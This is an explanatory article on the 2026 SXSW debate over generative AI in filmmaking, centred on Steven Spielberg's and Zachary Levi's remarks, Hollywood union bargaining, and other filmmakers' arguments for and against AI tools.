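# Spielberg, Levi and the SXSW 2026 debate over AI replacing creative workers

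## What did Spielberg, Levi and others say about AI at SXSW in March 2026?

In March 2026, the film director Steven Spielberg told an audience at South by Southwest (SXSW), a yearly festival of film, music and technology in Austin, Texas, that he had never used artificial intelligence (AI) on any of his films. He said he was not for AI "if it replaces a creative individual". A day later at the festival, the actor Zachary Levi said that AI's ramifications for Hollywood were "going to be dire". Both men mainly had in mind generative AI, which is software trained on large collections of text, images, sound or video to produce new material of the same kind, such as a page of dialogue or a shot of a street that no camera filmed.

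Neither Spielberg nor Levi called for a ban on AI. Spielberg said in the same answer that he supported AI in many fields, and Levi had acknowledged a month earlier that it could help a company with its workflows. Press accounts differ on what Spielberg meant and, to some extent, on his exact words.

### The festival, the unions and the 2023 strikes

A few people at the *Austin Chronicle*, a local weekly, started SXSW in the 1980s as a showcase for the city's musicians. *South by Southwest 2026* (Bost, 2026) traces the name to Alfred Hitchcock's film *North by Northwest*. SXSW's *Keynotes & Featured Sessions* (2026) lists three strands in the current programme: Innovation, Film & TV, and Music. People who sell AI tools and people who make films for a living therefore spend the same week in the same few hotels. The 2026 festival ran from 12 to 18 March and marked the event's fortieth year,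 according to V13's *Steven Spielberg Announced as SXSW 2026 Keynote* (2026). PwC's *What's next from SXSW 2026* (2026) put the crowd at more than 300,000.

People at SXSW talked about AI a great deal in 2026. No Film School's *SXSW 2026 Was Where Film and AI Met as Frenemies* (2026), by two journalists who covered the film festival, calls it one of the defining themes of the conversations, panels and screenings. According to the full headline of Mediaweek's *SXSW 2026* (2026), AI dominated the conversation in Austin.

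Hollywood's system of union bargaining helps explain why a director's passing remark made news. Most people who write or act in American film and television belong to a union. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents writers, and SAG-AFTRA represents screen actors and other performers. Both negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streamers. Their contracts usually last about three years. When talks fail, the union can strike, and much of the industry stops.

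Hollywood writers and actors both went on strike in 2023, the WGA from May to September and SAG-AFTRA from July to November. Pay was a large part of both disputes, but TheWrap reported while both strikes were under way that AI was also among the many central issues. According to Marketing Magazine's *Hollywood's AI Moment Has Arrived But Creativity Still Gets the Final Cut*, writers feared scripts generated by algorithms, which would replace work that studios would otherwise have hired people to do. Actors also worried about digital replicas, which are AI or computer-made versions of a real performer's face, body or voice. A studio that owned a replica might not need to hire the actor again.

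Both strikes ended in contracts with rules on AI. The WGA's was due to expire on 1 May 2026 and SAG-AFTRA's on 30 June. SAG-AFTRA and the AMPTP opened new talks that February, and Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* described AI as a critical part of them. The unions had already made their case at SXSW in March 2025, when SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chaired a panel called *The Future of Hollywood in an A.I.-Saturated World* with leaders from the writers', directors' and crew unions (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

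AI video models, which generate moving images from text, pictures or existing footage, had also become much more convincing. Earlier in the year, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had released one whose clips looked extremely realistic. Studios were spending money on AI while they negotiated over it. Netflix had just announced that it would buy a start-up owned by the actor and director Ben Affleck, whose AI supports post-production (the editing, effects and sound work that follows filming). Disney planned to let subscribers generate short videos of its characters.

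### Spielberg's keynote

Spielberg spoke from 1 to 2 pm on Friday 13 March in a ballroom of the Hilton in downtown Austin. Sean Fennessey interviewed him for a live recording of *The Big Picture*, the film podcast Fennessey hosts for The Ringer, Spotify's media company. The advance listing, SXSW's *Keynote* (2026), described a conversation about Spielberg's career, the future of moviegoing and *Disclosure Day*, his film about aliens, then due in cinemas in June. It did not mention AI as a topic.

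AI seems to have taken up little of the hour. Spielberg also talked about *Jaws*, childhood fears, how to move actors around a set and why people should watch films in a full theatre. No Film School's *Steven Spielberg Gave a Filmmaking Masterclass at SXSW* drew six lessons from the session, and AI is the fourth. When Fennessey looked back on the conversation in Spotify's *'The Big Picture' Co-Host Sean Fennessey on Spielberg* (2026), he picked out Spielberg's belief that humans are not alone on the planet and his mixture of certitude and vulnerability, but did not mention AI. Willix reports in *Steven Spielberg* that Spielberg said he did not want to "go into a whole rant" about it. His answer was therefore an aside in a conversation about his career, and it would be risky to read much into any single word of it.

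The subject appears to have come up through Spielberg's own *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, his 2001 film about a robot boy. Weekly Wilson's (2026) blog account of the keynote ties his remarks to the film's 25th anniversary and says he began by describing how closely he still involves himself in the writing. He then said, "I've never used AI on any of my films yet," according to the AFP report carried in RTÉ's *Steven Spielberg says AI cannot replace creativity*. No Film School and Willix both quote him as saying he was "for AI in many different disciplines", but he was not for AI that replaces a creative individual.

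His illustration was the writers' room, the group of writers who plan and draft a television series together. All the seats in his were occupied, he said, and No Film School has him finish the picture: "There's not any chair with a laptop in front of it." (One assumes that the writers do have laptops. The point is that no laptop has a chair of its own.)

Press versions of Spielberg's remarks differ slightly. AFP has "if it replaces" where No Film School has "that replaces", and Axios shortens "many different disciplines" to "many disciplines". More importantly, AFP runs the sentence about his films straight into the one about the writers' room, which makes it sound as if his films have such a room. In No Film School's longer quotation, he introduces the room with the word "television". On that reading, he made two separate claims, that he has not used AI on the films he directs and that people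 fill every seat at the writers' table on television work. The recording, The Ringer's *The Steven Spielberg Conversation* (2026), came out ten days after the event and has the exact wording.

Spielberg's "yet" has attracted the most comment. YMCinema's *Steven Spielberg* (2026) argued the day after the keynote that it "leaves the door open", since AI tools are already entering editing, visual effects, sound design and script development. The word does not appear in Weekly Wilson's account, though its quotations are loose throughout. Spielberg was speaking off the cuff and may not have meant much by "yet", but his other remarks also leave room for using AI. "I've never used AI" describes only his past films, and he said he was for AI in many disciplines, without ruling out that some of them are in film. He was more explicit in May, when he told another podcast that AI could be a tool as long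 as it did not have the last word on anything creative.

Weekly Wilson reports applause after "creative individual", while Deccan Chronicle (2026) reports it after the line about the occupied seats. The two sentences came close together, so the audience may have clapped at both. Neither account records applause for Spielberg's view that AI is welcome in many disciplines. The audience had reserved places in advance to hear Spielberg talk about movies, so its enthusiasm is poor evidence of what the industry as a whole thinks, let alone the public.

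In every account of the answer, Spielberg gives no reason for his principle. He does not say that AI writes badly, takes work from people who need it, or copies other writers' scripts, which are different objections that call for different evidence. He also does not say who counts as a creative individual. A screenwriter plainly does, but the number of people on a film crew his principle would protect depends heavily on whether it also covers editors and the artists who paint backgrounds for visual effects.

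### Levi at Axios House

Levi, best known for the superhero film *Shazam!*, spoke the next day. Axios (2026) lists a conversation with him on Saturday 14 March, at the happy hour at Axios House, the news outlet's festival venue.

Levi said that everyone who runs a business and employs human beings will at some point look at "a shiny thing" and ask how much of the workforce it could replace. "And we need to be conscious of that," he said. He added, "I think in Hollywood, the ramifications are going to be dire." The wording comes from Boyle's *Does Zachary Levi Think AI Will Be a Disaster for Hollywood?*; a headline elsewhere has "consequences" instead of "ramifications".

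Spielberg described his own practice and said what he favoured, whereas Levi made a forecast. It is more about managers than machines, since it requires only that AI be good enough to tempt employers and that enough of them give in. It is also vague. Levi gave no number or date and named no particular trade, so almost any bad year in Hollywood could seem to confirm it. Boyle takes him to mean both that people will lose their jobs and that creativity will drain away, but the first could happen without the second.

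Levi held this view before the new video models of 2026 appeared. At a fan convention in Chicago during the 2023 strikes, he warned that AI "can very quickly consume" any field. He also has a business based on this view, the production company Wyldwood, which he founded in 2020. Boyle describes its purpose as making room for projects entirely free from AI. Levi's own description, from February 2026, is less strict. He said Wyldwood would follow a rule that "we use AI to optimize workflows and stuff" but people make the films, shows, games and music. He compared the result to certified organic food and said the public deserved "at least some option" of that kind.

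Comparing human-made films to organic food implies that films made with AI have become the norm, since organic food is a minority product with its own label and usually a higher price. Levi was asking for a protected place for human-made films rather than a general halt to making films with AI, which fits his pessimism about what everyone else will do.

It also shows how much Spielberg's position depends on his power. As chairman of Amblin Entertainment, his production company, he is well placed to insist on a person in every chair. Levi was talking about owners and executives who have no such attachment, and about their employees, who mostly have no say. Levi could therefore be right about the rest of the industry even if everything Spielberg said about his writers' room is true.

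### The producers of *The AI Doc*

On 15 March three producers of a documentary about AI, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, held their own panel. Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell directed the film. The producers were Daniel Kwan, co-director of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*; Ted Tremper, who has worked on the satirical news programme *The Daily Show*; and Diane Becker, producer of the documentary *Navalny*. SXSW billed the team as Academy Award winners, and its members had won for earlier films. The fullest account of the panel, No Film School's *Daniel Kwan Spent 3 Years Staring into the AI Abyss* (2026), calls *The AI Doc* itself an Academy Award winner.

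Kwan spoke mainly about grief. "The future we thought we were going to live in no longer exists," he said, and he thought that people in film would have to mourn it together before they could do anything useful. But he also spoke against technological determinism, the belief that a technology must develop in one way whatever people want. He thought that old expectations were lost, such as the expectation that a craft learned at twenty will still pay at fifty, but that what comes next is still open.

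Tremper said that AI is everywhere and "we didn't consent to that". He saw consumer pressure as part of the remedy, arguing that people who pay $20 a month for an AI service can bring about change whatever the head of the company wants. AI companies do compete for subscribers, but this gives film workers little influence, because studios decide whether to use a video model on a production, and an editor who cancels a subscription at home doesn't affect that decision. In Hollywood, union contracts have been the practical way for workers to give or withhold consent.

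The third theme was coalition. Kwan said the only dividing line that matters is between "those who want to work together and those who do not". He wanted the largest possible group, even if its members had to put aside some difficult ideological differences. He also wanted them to argue in good faith, since he believed new ideas need conflict. Tremper asked for humility, arguing that AI is too large for any one person to understand. The panel also recommended some technology, including Polis, an online tool for finding where a large group of people agree.

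The producers drew a different line from either Spielberg or Levi. A visual effects artist who uses AI every day could be on the producers' side of it, while a purist who refuses to talk to that artist could be on the other. This has obvious advantages as a way to organise an industry before a contract negotiation, but a coalition that includes both people will eventually have to decide which uses of AI it accepts.

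### The case for AI at the festival

AI also had many supporters at SXSW. On the day of Spielberg's keynote, SXSW's *The Creative Renaissance* (2026) session brought together a former Netflix employee and speakers from OpenAI and Artlist, an AI video platform based in Tel Aviv. The organisers promised to move past the "replacement" debate and show how professionals were already using AI to "amplify human intent". They also claimed that modern production works on a "don't ask, don't tell" basis, with many people using AI and few admitting it. If that is true, public statements such as Spielberg's are a poor guide to how filmmakers use AI. But the claim comes from a conference programme, and companies that sell AI tools benefit if filmmakers believe their peers already use them, so it needs better evidence.

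Joshua Davies, Artlist's chief innovation officer, told AFP during the festival that his company's tools could fill in what a production cannot afford to shoot. He conceded that the new video models had "struck fear in the hearts of everybody", but he did not believe the end result would be an industry in which no one works. On 16 March, another SXSW session, *Harnessing AI to Serve Creators and Customers* (2026), covered the commercial side of the subject, with an Axios reporter among the speakers.

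The two camps share much of their vocabulary. Davies said that people crave the human element. The stated aim of the session with OpenAI was to amplify people, not replace them. Albert Cheng, who runs the AI studio at Amazon MGM Studios, told Axios the same month that AI "must be human-centered" and that his company would always use human writers, actors and directors. Almost nobody in this debate publicly supports replacement, so we can't learn much about a speaker's position from a statement against it alone. Cheng also said that AI could let a studio make five films for what it typically spends on one. Levi's fear and Cheng's hope both start from that saving, which may pay for more work if the studio makes five films but will leave many people out of a job if it makes only one or two.

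### Two readings of Spielberg

AFP reported that Spielberg was "drawing a line in the sand". But Axios cited his words as evidence that well-known directors "are starting to lighten their negative rhetoric around AI", and concluded that universal fear had given way to curiosity.

The disagreement comes from what each outlet left out. Both reports include Spielberg's objection to AI replacing creative workers. AFP's report, as RTÉ ran it, also includes his remarks that he had never used AI on a film and that his writers' room was full, but it omits his remark about AI in many disciplines, so a reader would take him for an opponent. Axios includes that remark but omits the other two, so its readers would take him for a cautious convert.

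AFP is more accurate on the point that concerned Spielberg most, since he plainly named something he would not accept. But calling it a line in the sand suggests that he rejected AI as such, when he rejected only one use of it. RTÉ's headline for the story is less accurate. It has Spielberg saying that AI cannot replace creativity, but his quoted words concern what he supports and make no claim about what AI can do. Davies, who sells AI tools, was the person in the story who said that human creativity would prevail.

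The Axios reading has a different weakness. "Starting to lighten" describes a change over time, but the article cites no earlier, harsher comments by Spielberg to compare with those he made in March 2026. He is also its only example of a director whose tone has softened. Axios also had evidence against its larger claim that fear has turned into curiosity, since Levi had just used the word "dire" at its own happy hour.

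Spielberg rejects AI as a substitute for a creative person but accepts it elsewhere. Levi goes further and would keep AI out of the making of art altogether, at least at his own company, but he too allows it in the workflow. The word "reject" does not fit the producers of *The AI Doc*, who recommended some new technology themselves and wanted users of AI in their coalition. They objected that a handful of companies had made the decision for everyone else.

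## Where does Spielberg draw the line between a tool and a replacement?

In Austin, Spielberg opposed AI that replaces a creative individual but gave no reasons. He gave several on 27 May 2026, in an interview for *IMO*, the podcast that Michelle Obama hosts with her brother, Craig Robinson. He objected to a computer taking a writer's place, to a computer having the last word, and to the idea that something without feelings could do creative work. These objections can lead to opposite judgments of the same use of AI. If a film's designer uses an image generator and makes every decision but hires fewer artists, the computer doesn't have the last word, but it has still taken artists' places.

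### The *IMO* interview

AI came up late in the conversation. Complex's *Steven Spielberg Says AI Should Be A 'Tool'* places his remark about the soul an hour and 16 minutes in. According to TheWrap's *Steven Spielberg Says He Is 'Withholding Judgment' on AI*, he said he was withholding judgment until he saw how people were actually using the technology. He also said that, from what he had read, China was ahead. He could see a use for AI in medicine and in helping teachers plan a curriculum.

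He had already made up his mind about writers' rooms. In Austin he had described a table with a person in every seat. Now he described six writers and an empty chair with a computer in front of it, "and it's the seventh writer". He was not willing to make that substitution. "I don't believe there is any substitute for the soul," he said, and he doubted that anyone could invent an algorithm for one. 80 Level's *Steven Spielberg On AI In Filmmaking*, which prints the longest version of the answer, also has him saying that he does not believe in "its sentience", meaning the computer's capacity to feel. (Other outlets have only "sentience", which makes for an odd sentence, but he was clearly talking about the computer.)

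Spielberg said he would be happy for AI to help him find locations. He did not want it to tell him that he had the wrong antagonist, how to write a character's dialogue or where to put the camera. He also did not want it to tell him what a set should look like, "unless AI is simply a tool in a large tool ..." belonging to the production designer, who is in charge of how a film looks. His general rule was "do not use AI as the final word on anything creative".

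No Film School's *Steven Spielberg Draws a Hard Line on AI* interprets his position as allowing AI for logistics but not for artistry. That fairly describes his view on locations, but not on the production designer, an artist who may still use AI. Choosing locations isn't purely logistical either, since shooting on a different street changes the scene to some extent.

### Three tests

One of his objections concerns jobs and amounts to a replacement test, under which AI should not do creative work that an employer would otherwise have hired a person to do. The test rests on the premises that people who do creative work have some claim to go on doing it, and that an employer who gives the work to a machine overrides that claim.

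Spielberg had explained why this matters to him a year earlier, in a Reuters interview that BusinessWorld carried. He had planned to make the dinosaurs of *Jurassic Park* (1993) with Phil Tippett, a stop-motion animator who moved physical models slightly between frames. Then Dennis Muren, a visual effects artist, proposed computer-generated dinosaurs from the effects company Industrial Light & Magic. The change "made certain careers somewhat extinct", Spielberg said, and he was therefore "very sensitive to things that AI may do to take work away". Under the replacement test, a writer may use AI for her own work if she and her colleagues keep their jobs, but a studio may not put a computer in the seventh chair if it would otherwise have paid a person to sit there, even if the computer's scripts are excellent.

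The final-say test assumes that the people who make a film should be responsible for its creative choices, and that they remain responsible when a machine makes suggestions but not when it makes the decision. Spielberg held something like this view in 2023, when he told the talk-show host Stephen Colbert that people were "giving the computer autonomy over your point of view", according to Bang Premier's *Steven Spielberg*. The test permits a great deal of AI use. A production designer may generate a thousand images as long as she picks the one to build, but a studio may not let software choose the ending.

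On its own, the final-say test would protect very few people. A powerful director already has the final say over almost everyone else's work, so a director who replaced the whole art department with software and personally approved each image would pass the test.

Spielberg's examples are stricter than his rule against giving AI the final word. A director can ignore a software suggestion that he has the wrong antagonist, just as directors ignore notes from executives, so the software does not have the final word. But in the Reuters interview, Spielberg said he did not want AI as a "non-human collaborator" in working out his creative thinking. He seems to refuse even its advice on story, dialogue and camera, though he would let a production designer take it.

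The feeling test is about what the work requires. Its premises are that creative work has to come from someone who feels, that computers do not feel, and that no one will invent an algorithm that does. If they are right, a computer cannot do creative work, or at least not properly. Under this test, AI may draw up budgets and schedules but may not write dialogue, even if no writer loses pay and a person approves every line.

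Spielberg's example of a computer as the seventh writer does not keep the tests separate. The six human writers still have their jobs, and he does not say that the computer can overrule them, so it may well pass the final-say test. It fails the replacement test only if the studio would otherwise have hired a seventh person. Spielberg's stated objection was that the computer has no soul, which is the only reason that excludes it regardless of who has the final say or whether it took someone's job.

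### A hypothetical case: one concept artist instead of three

In a hypothetical film, the production designer would normally hire three concept artists to paint early pictures of the sets. Instead, she produces rough variations with an image generator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, then picks the best and hires one artist to develop them. She still makes every decision, but she hires two fewer artists.

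The designer easily passes the final-say test, and what she does closely matches what Spielberg permitted production designers to do. She fails the replacement test because two people have lost work. What she does also conflicts with what he said in Austin if a concept artist counts as a creative individual, which would be hard to deny of someone who invents the look of imaginary places. The result of the feeling test is unclear, because the pictures pass if a person with feelings only has to choose them, but most fail if each one has to begin with somebody's feelings.

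Suppose instead that the film is small and the designer could only have afforded one artist. The software, the pictures and the decisions are the same, but nobody has lost work, so she passes the replacement test. Whether AI is a tool or a replacement can therefore depend on the film's budget, even when people use the software in the same way.

This makes the replacement test hard for an outsider to apply. In the first version of the case, the designer never contacts the two missing artists, so nobody is dismissed, and she can truthfully say that AI was one of her many tools. To know whether it replaced anyone, an observer would need to know whom she would have hired without it.

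At least one studio has adopted a version of the final-say test. Albert Cheng of Amazon MGM Studios described to Axios a "creator in the loop" model, which uses AI throughout production but leaves the decisions to humans. His promise to keep using people covers heads of department, such as production designers, but not the concept artists who work for them, so the studio could keep it and still hire one concept artist instead of three.

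Spielberg might answer that the words "simply a tool" exclude this case, since software that does the work of two people is more than a tool. On that reading, a use of AI has to pass all three tests, so keeping the final say is not enough. This is probably the most consistent version of his position, and it fits his concern about the careers that ended after *Jurassic Park*. But it creates a problem for his views on finding locations.

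Location scouts find, visit and photograph places to film. Spielberg said that AI could save "us all a lot of legwork", but productions pay scouts for that legwork, and The Independent's *Steven Spielberg rejects Emily Blunt claim he suggested AI* (2026) notes that people usually do it. If software cuts a list of two hundred warehouses to ten, a scout must still visit the ten and somebody must still choose. But the production will pay for fewer days of scouting, and perhaps fewer scouts. By the replacement test, this should be as objectionable as hiring one concept artist instead of three.

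It would be hard for Spielberg to argue that scouts are not creative individuals, because a location greatly affects what the camera can show. He could more plausibly say that searching is drudgery and only choosing is creative. But painting the thirtieth variation on a doorway is also drudgery, and a junior concept artist may depend on being paid for it. In the Reuters interview he was also open to AI in budgeting and planning, which are people's jobs too. His position therefore protects writers much more firmly than many below-the-line workers (the crew and technical staff), although the lost careers he mentioned were in animation.

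### What the claim about the soul means

Spielberg has connected AI with the soul since at least 2023. That year he told Colbert that the soul was "unimaginable and ineffable" and that no algorithm could create it, and said the thought of machines writing books, films and music terrified him, as Fox News reported. He may have meant that machine-made work will be worse because its maker has felt nothing, or that a film made by people has a value that a machine-made film lacks, however good it is.

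Sam Wheeler, executive director of the Writers Guild of America East, offered a testable version of the claim about quality at SXSW in 2025. SAG-AFTRA reports that he asked whether an AI that has never had its heart broken or lost a job is ever going to surprise us. If viewers who didn't know who had written a script were as surprised and moved by a machine's work as by a person's, that would be evidence against Wheeler's argument.

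The claim about origin would survive the same result. The actor Leonardo DiCaprio made such a claim in December 2025, when he called some musical mash-ups "absolutely brilliant" and still found no humanity in them, according to Open Magazine's *Spielberg Draws the Line*. A blind test could not refute him, because he has already granted that the work is good. (He did add a prediction that evidence could test, which is that such work enjoys its 15 minutes of fame and then disappears.)

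Spielberg's words fit the claim about origin better. He told *IMO* that a computer that "thinks it feels more than we feel" was anathema to the way he was raised and to how he would practise his trade, which is a statement about his values rather than a prediction about scripts. His film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, which Big Think notes was adapted from a Brian Aldiss short story, also fits that claim. Its robot hero, David, longs to be human. In the 2023 interview, quoted by Sportskeeda, Spielberg said the robots that outlast humanity in the film are devoted to David because he was "touched by human hands", which means they value him for who made him.

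The film also depicts a sentient machine, which Spielberg now says he does not believe in. He called David, the robot child, the first version of a sentient being. Directors often film things they think are impossible, so the film does not contradict his current view. He told Reuters that it was less about artificial intelligence than about whether a mother can love a robot child. The film therefore helps explain what he cares about, but it is not evidence about what computers can write.

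If Spielberg means the claim about origin, no experiment on quality could refute it. His claim that nobody will ever invent an algorithm for the soul is no easier to test, because nobody could check whether a machine had something he himself calls ineffable. He could still be right. Many people reasonably prefer a clumsy letter from a friend to an elegant one from a stranger. But we can't infer from this how many viewers feel the same way about films, or whether studios that ignore the preference will lose money.

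The best defence of Spielberg's view is that writing is a way for one person to tell other people something, so it needs somebody who means it. Earlier in the *IMO* conversation he said, "You can't write anything until you have something to say," and TheWrap quotes him adding that it simply has to be important to the writer. A computer can produce a moving speech about grief, but if nobody means anything by it, the speech is not communication. This argument does not depend on the soul, and it would hold even if machines became better stylists than people.

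The defence is weaker for the writers' room, where Spielberg most wants to apply it. Staff writers on a television series mostly write for characters somebody else invented, and in some weeks they may have nothing urgent to say. The defence also allows a writer who has something to say to use AI to help her say it. Spielberg might accept that from others, as he does with the production designer, but his remark about dialogue suggests he would not do it himself.

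### The alien voice in *Disclosure Day*

In *Disclosure Day*, Emily Blunt plays a television weather presenter who suddenly begins to speak an alien language. While promoting the film, Blunt told Entertainment Tonight that Spielberg had offered her a choice: "We could do it with AI, or you could do it." She said she told him she was confident she could make some weird noises. In June 2026 Spielberg denied the story to ITV News. "I would never use AI," he said, adding that he would not have used it even if Blunt had been unable to make the sounds.

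Blunt and Spielberg remember the conversation differently, and there is little reason to trust one memory over the other. But according to The Express Tribune's *Steven Spielberg denies Emily Blunt's comments about AI in 'Disclosure Day'* (2026), they agree that the sounds in the film came from Blunt. She told another interviewer that the team placed one microphone at her mouth and another at her throat, and that the sound designer then worked on the recordings.

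According to The Independent, Spielberg also said that without Blunt he would have taken the sound of an animal, such as a dolphin or an elephant, and changed its speed or reversed it. A dolphin would have replaced Blunt in the soundtrack as completely as an AI voice would, and it presumably has no feelings about her character. If the dolphin is acceptable, it must be because of the sound designer, who hears something useful in the recording and works on it until it suits the scene.

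The film's sound designer, Gary Rydstrom, says in Dolby's *Episode 295* (2026) that the team worked from a single word, "Empathy", based on what Spielberg had told them early on. Rydstrom could follow that direction with a dolphin sound or, presumably, with one from an AI model, and he would have kept his job and his control over the result either way. The AI sound would have taken work from no one, except perhaps whoever recorded the dolphin. Spielberg says he would still have refused it, so he was applying a stricter rule than the one he gave on *IMO*. The stricter rule may simply reflect how he likes to work, and a director can have such a preference without a general argument for it.

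### What would count as using AI?

RTÉ quoted Spielberg as saying in Austin, "I've never used AI on any of my films yet". Whether that is true depends on what he meant by "AI" and, to a lesser extent, by "my films".

He cannot have meant software in general. *Jurassic Park* helped make computer-generated images famous, and *The Disclosure Day Animals Freaked Me Out* (Rawden, 2026) describes one critic's unease at the computer-generated animals in *Disclosure Day*. *Steven Spielberg proves he's a relatable king* (Garside, 2026) reports that he wrote the film's story in a notes app on his iPad. With traditional effects software, artists build an animal and control how it moves, so the software does not need to learn from examples what a deer looks like.

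Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, is harder to rule out. Effects artists now use it for routine jobs such as rotoscoping (tracing around an actor frame by frame so that the background can be changed). *How they made the new 'Lilo & Stitch'*, a programme list from the effects podcast befores & afters, includes an episode on the machine learning now built into Silhouette, a well-known rotoscoping program. *Winter 2026* (2026), an issue of the Visual Effects Society's magazine VFX Voice, has a feature on training AI to help artists.

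Several companies and hundreds of artists may work on a large effects film, and the director would not normally know which of them had used a machine-learning feature to cut an actor out of a shot. If every such use counts as using AI, few directors of recent effects films could confidently say "never". This is a reason to ask what Spielberg meant, but it is not evidence that anyone used these tools on one of his films.

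He more likely meant that generative AI had not produced anything audiences see or hear in his films, and that he had not asked AI to help him make creative decisions. In the Reuters interview he said he did not want to use AI "in front of the camera", and there too he spoke of AI as a possible collaborator. If that is what he meant, his claim is plausible, and Blunt's story does not contradict it, since even in her version he only offered to use AI. "My films" probably means those he directed. He is also an executive producer of films that other people directed, including *Jurassic World: Rebirth*, and he may know much less about how those were made.

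SlashFilm named Spielberg as a member of the advisory board of Wonder Dynamics, an AI start-up co-founded by Tye Sheridan, who starred in his film *Ready Player One*. Los Angeles Business Journal still listed him there when the company was about to preview its product at an earlier SXSW. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the product turns ordinary video into 3D animation for a fraction of what studios usually spend on motion capture, which records an actor's movements to animate a digital character. Advising a company is different from using its product on a film, so this role does not undermine his claim to have "never used AI". But motion capture employs people, and a much cheaper substitute could fail the replacement test by taking their work, even though it might let small productions make films they could not otherwise afford.

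### Has the line moved?

The "yet" in Spielberg's statement looks more deliberate in light of what he told Reuters in June 2025. He said then that he did not want AI in front of the camera "right now", and added, "Not quite yet." In the version of the interview that TimesLIVE (2025) ran, he also said that he had drawn a line in the sand, not in cement, which gave him "wiggle room" to change his mind. After SXSW, though, AFP used the same image to suggest that he was taking a firm stand.

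Spielberg's comments became milder for a time. In 2023, the thought of machine-made art terrified him. By 2025 he was open to using AI for budgeting and planning, and in May 2026 he welcomed its help with locations and accepted it as one of the production designer's tools. This partly supports Axios's claim that well-known directors were softening. But he had been answering different questions, and his fear in 2023 was of machines writing whole works, which he still opposes. When ITV News asked him about Blunt's story in June 2026, he said he would never use AI, without the "yet" he had added before.

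## What do other filmmakers say for and against using AI?

Spielberg traces his worry about lost careers to the computer-generated dinosaurs of *Jurassic Park*, made by Industrial Light & Magic, the effects company George Lucas founded. Lucas, who has known Spielberg since they were students, takes almost the opposite view of AI, calling it progress that he thinks nobody can stop. Other directors, producers and actors disagree about what AI does to films and the people who make them. Several advise AI companies, work with them or run businesses that compete with them.

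### AI as the next film technology

In *The Last Picture Show*, a July 2026 interview in A Rabbit's Foot about his new museum in Los Angeles, Lucas said that AI makes films much easier to make and that "there's nothing you can do about it." He compared its opponents to people who preferred the horse and buggy because cars break down and armies would turn them into tanks. He tells friends who swear they will never shoot digitally that cinema is the moving image: "It's not a technology, it's an idea." On that view, a film is still a film whether its pictures come from celluloid, a digital camera or a video model.

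Cary Woods, who produced *Kids* and *Scream*, made a more careful version of the argument in Newsweek that November. Woods (2026) points out in *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter* that sound, digital cameras and computer effects all changed cinema without removing the need for creative vision. He would still set rules on permission, pay and the use of a person's likeness. AI companies also like the comparison with earlier technology. Lang (2026) reports in *Pixar Co-Founder Ed Catmull Joins Jury For GenAI Film Competition* that Higgsfield AI boasted "the man who invented 3D graphics" would judge its $1 million contest.

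Neither Lucas nor Woods is neutral. Lucas spent decades building digital tools for effects and editing, and Woods could make more films if they cost less. Lucas sold Industrial Light & Magic to Disney with the rest of his company in 2012. The studio has since presented a two-minute AI-generated video of hybrid animals, which TechSpot's *George Lucas says rejecting AI is like choosing the horse and buggy* (2026) describes without enthusiasm.

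History supports their view that cinema will survive, but it offers less reassurance about jobs. Before sound arrived in the late 1920s, thousands of American musicians made a living accompanying silent films. Most of them lost that work within a few years, because one recording could play in every cinema in the country. Their union ran newspaper advertisements that portrayed recorded music as a robot. Sound also created jobs for recordists, mixers and writers of dialogue, but the musicians who had played in cinemas could seldom take them.

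Computer effects did less harm to film jobs. They replaced stop-motion in most live-action films, but the effects business grew until a single large film could employ hundreds of artists. Phil Tippett stayed on *Jurassic Park* after Spielberg gave up his stop-motion dinosaurs, supervising how the digital ones moved, and his studio later took up computer animation. So an earlier technology could be good for film employment overall and still end some people's careers, and those lost careers are what bother Spielberg.

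Much of the new employment from sound and computer graphics came from work that the machines could not do. A soundtrack still needs someone to play the violin, and a digital dinosaur needs an animator. But a generative AI video model can produce the performance or the drawing itself, so a studio may need fewer new people to work with it. Unlike a microphone, it also has to learn from films and pictures that other people made.

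Another difference is that a director starts with less control over a video model's output than over an animator's shot. In an older interview with the American Society of Cinematographers, Lucas said digital technology served the desire of artists "to be able to manipulate and control what's going on in front of them". But a director who types a description into a video model gets many details that nobody chose, though she can reject or edit the result.

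Lucas and Woods could reply that software has been making some of these choices for years. Daniel Kwan, a producer of *The AI Doc* and no AI enthusiast, says filmmakers have used versions of AI for crowd simulation since *The Lord of the Rings*. That software works out how each soldier in a digital army moves, a job that would once have required extras or animators. So the difference is partly one of degree and depends on the tool. The A.V. Club complained that Lucas did not distinguish between the voice software used on *The Brutalist* and the wholesale regeneration of a blockbuster. His comparison suits the voice software quite well but is a poor fit for the regenerated blockbuster.

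The car is also an odd example to choose if the point is that people can do nothing. Governments licensed drivers, set speed limits and made manufacturers fit seat belts. Lucas himself wants the law to punish people who use AI illegally, so he accepts that society can set some of the terms. (The car was also very bad for coachmen, to say nothing of the horses.)

### Planning a film and explaining it to the crew

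Martin Scorsese has made the case for using AI to help directors show their crews what they have in mind. A rough image does this better than a speech, and it lets the cinematographer object before anyone builds the set. According to *Ron Howard Thinks Audiences Will Decide Whether AI Films Succeed*, an account of a June 2026 event, Scorsese had just become an adviser to Black Forest Labs, a German AI start-up. He said its technology could make storyboarding, the drawing of planned shots in sequence, more efficient.

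The writer and director Eliza McNitt makes a similar argument. At a conference that October, she said AI tools "allow me to communicate so much more clearly with my crew" (Loving, 2026, *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions*). She too has ties to the AI industry. She collaborated with Google DeepMind on her short film *Ancestra*, which mixes live action with generative AI, according to Sundance Collab's *Story Forum*.

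Many productions already pay people to turn a director's ideas into pictures. A storyboard artist may also notice that a shot won't work or suggest a better one, and software that draws whatever the director asks for is less likely to do either. But many directors either can't afford an artist or draw their own sketches. Scorsese has drawn his own storyboards for much of his career, so AI might mostly replace his own drawing. On a large studio film, it could replace a member of the art department, like the concept artists in the hypothetical case above.

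Directors also disagree about how much AI helps now. Gareth Edwards, who directed *Jurassic World Rebirth*, called generative AI a "genius at helping you", according to TechSpot. Ron Howard, who directed *A Beautiful Mind*, had expected lower costs and quicker editing, but said in June that he had yet to see either in his own work. His admission is more credible because he was an AI company's guest and praise would have been easier.

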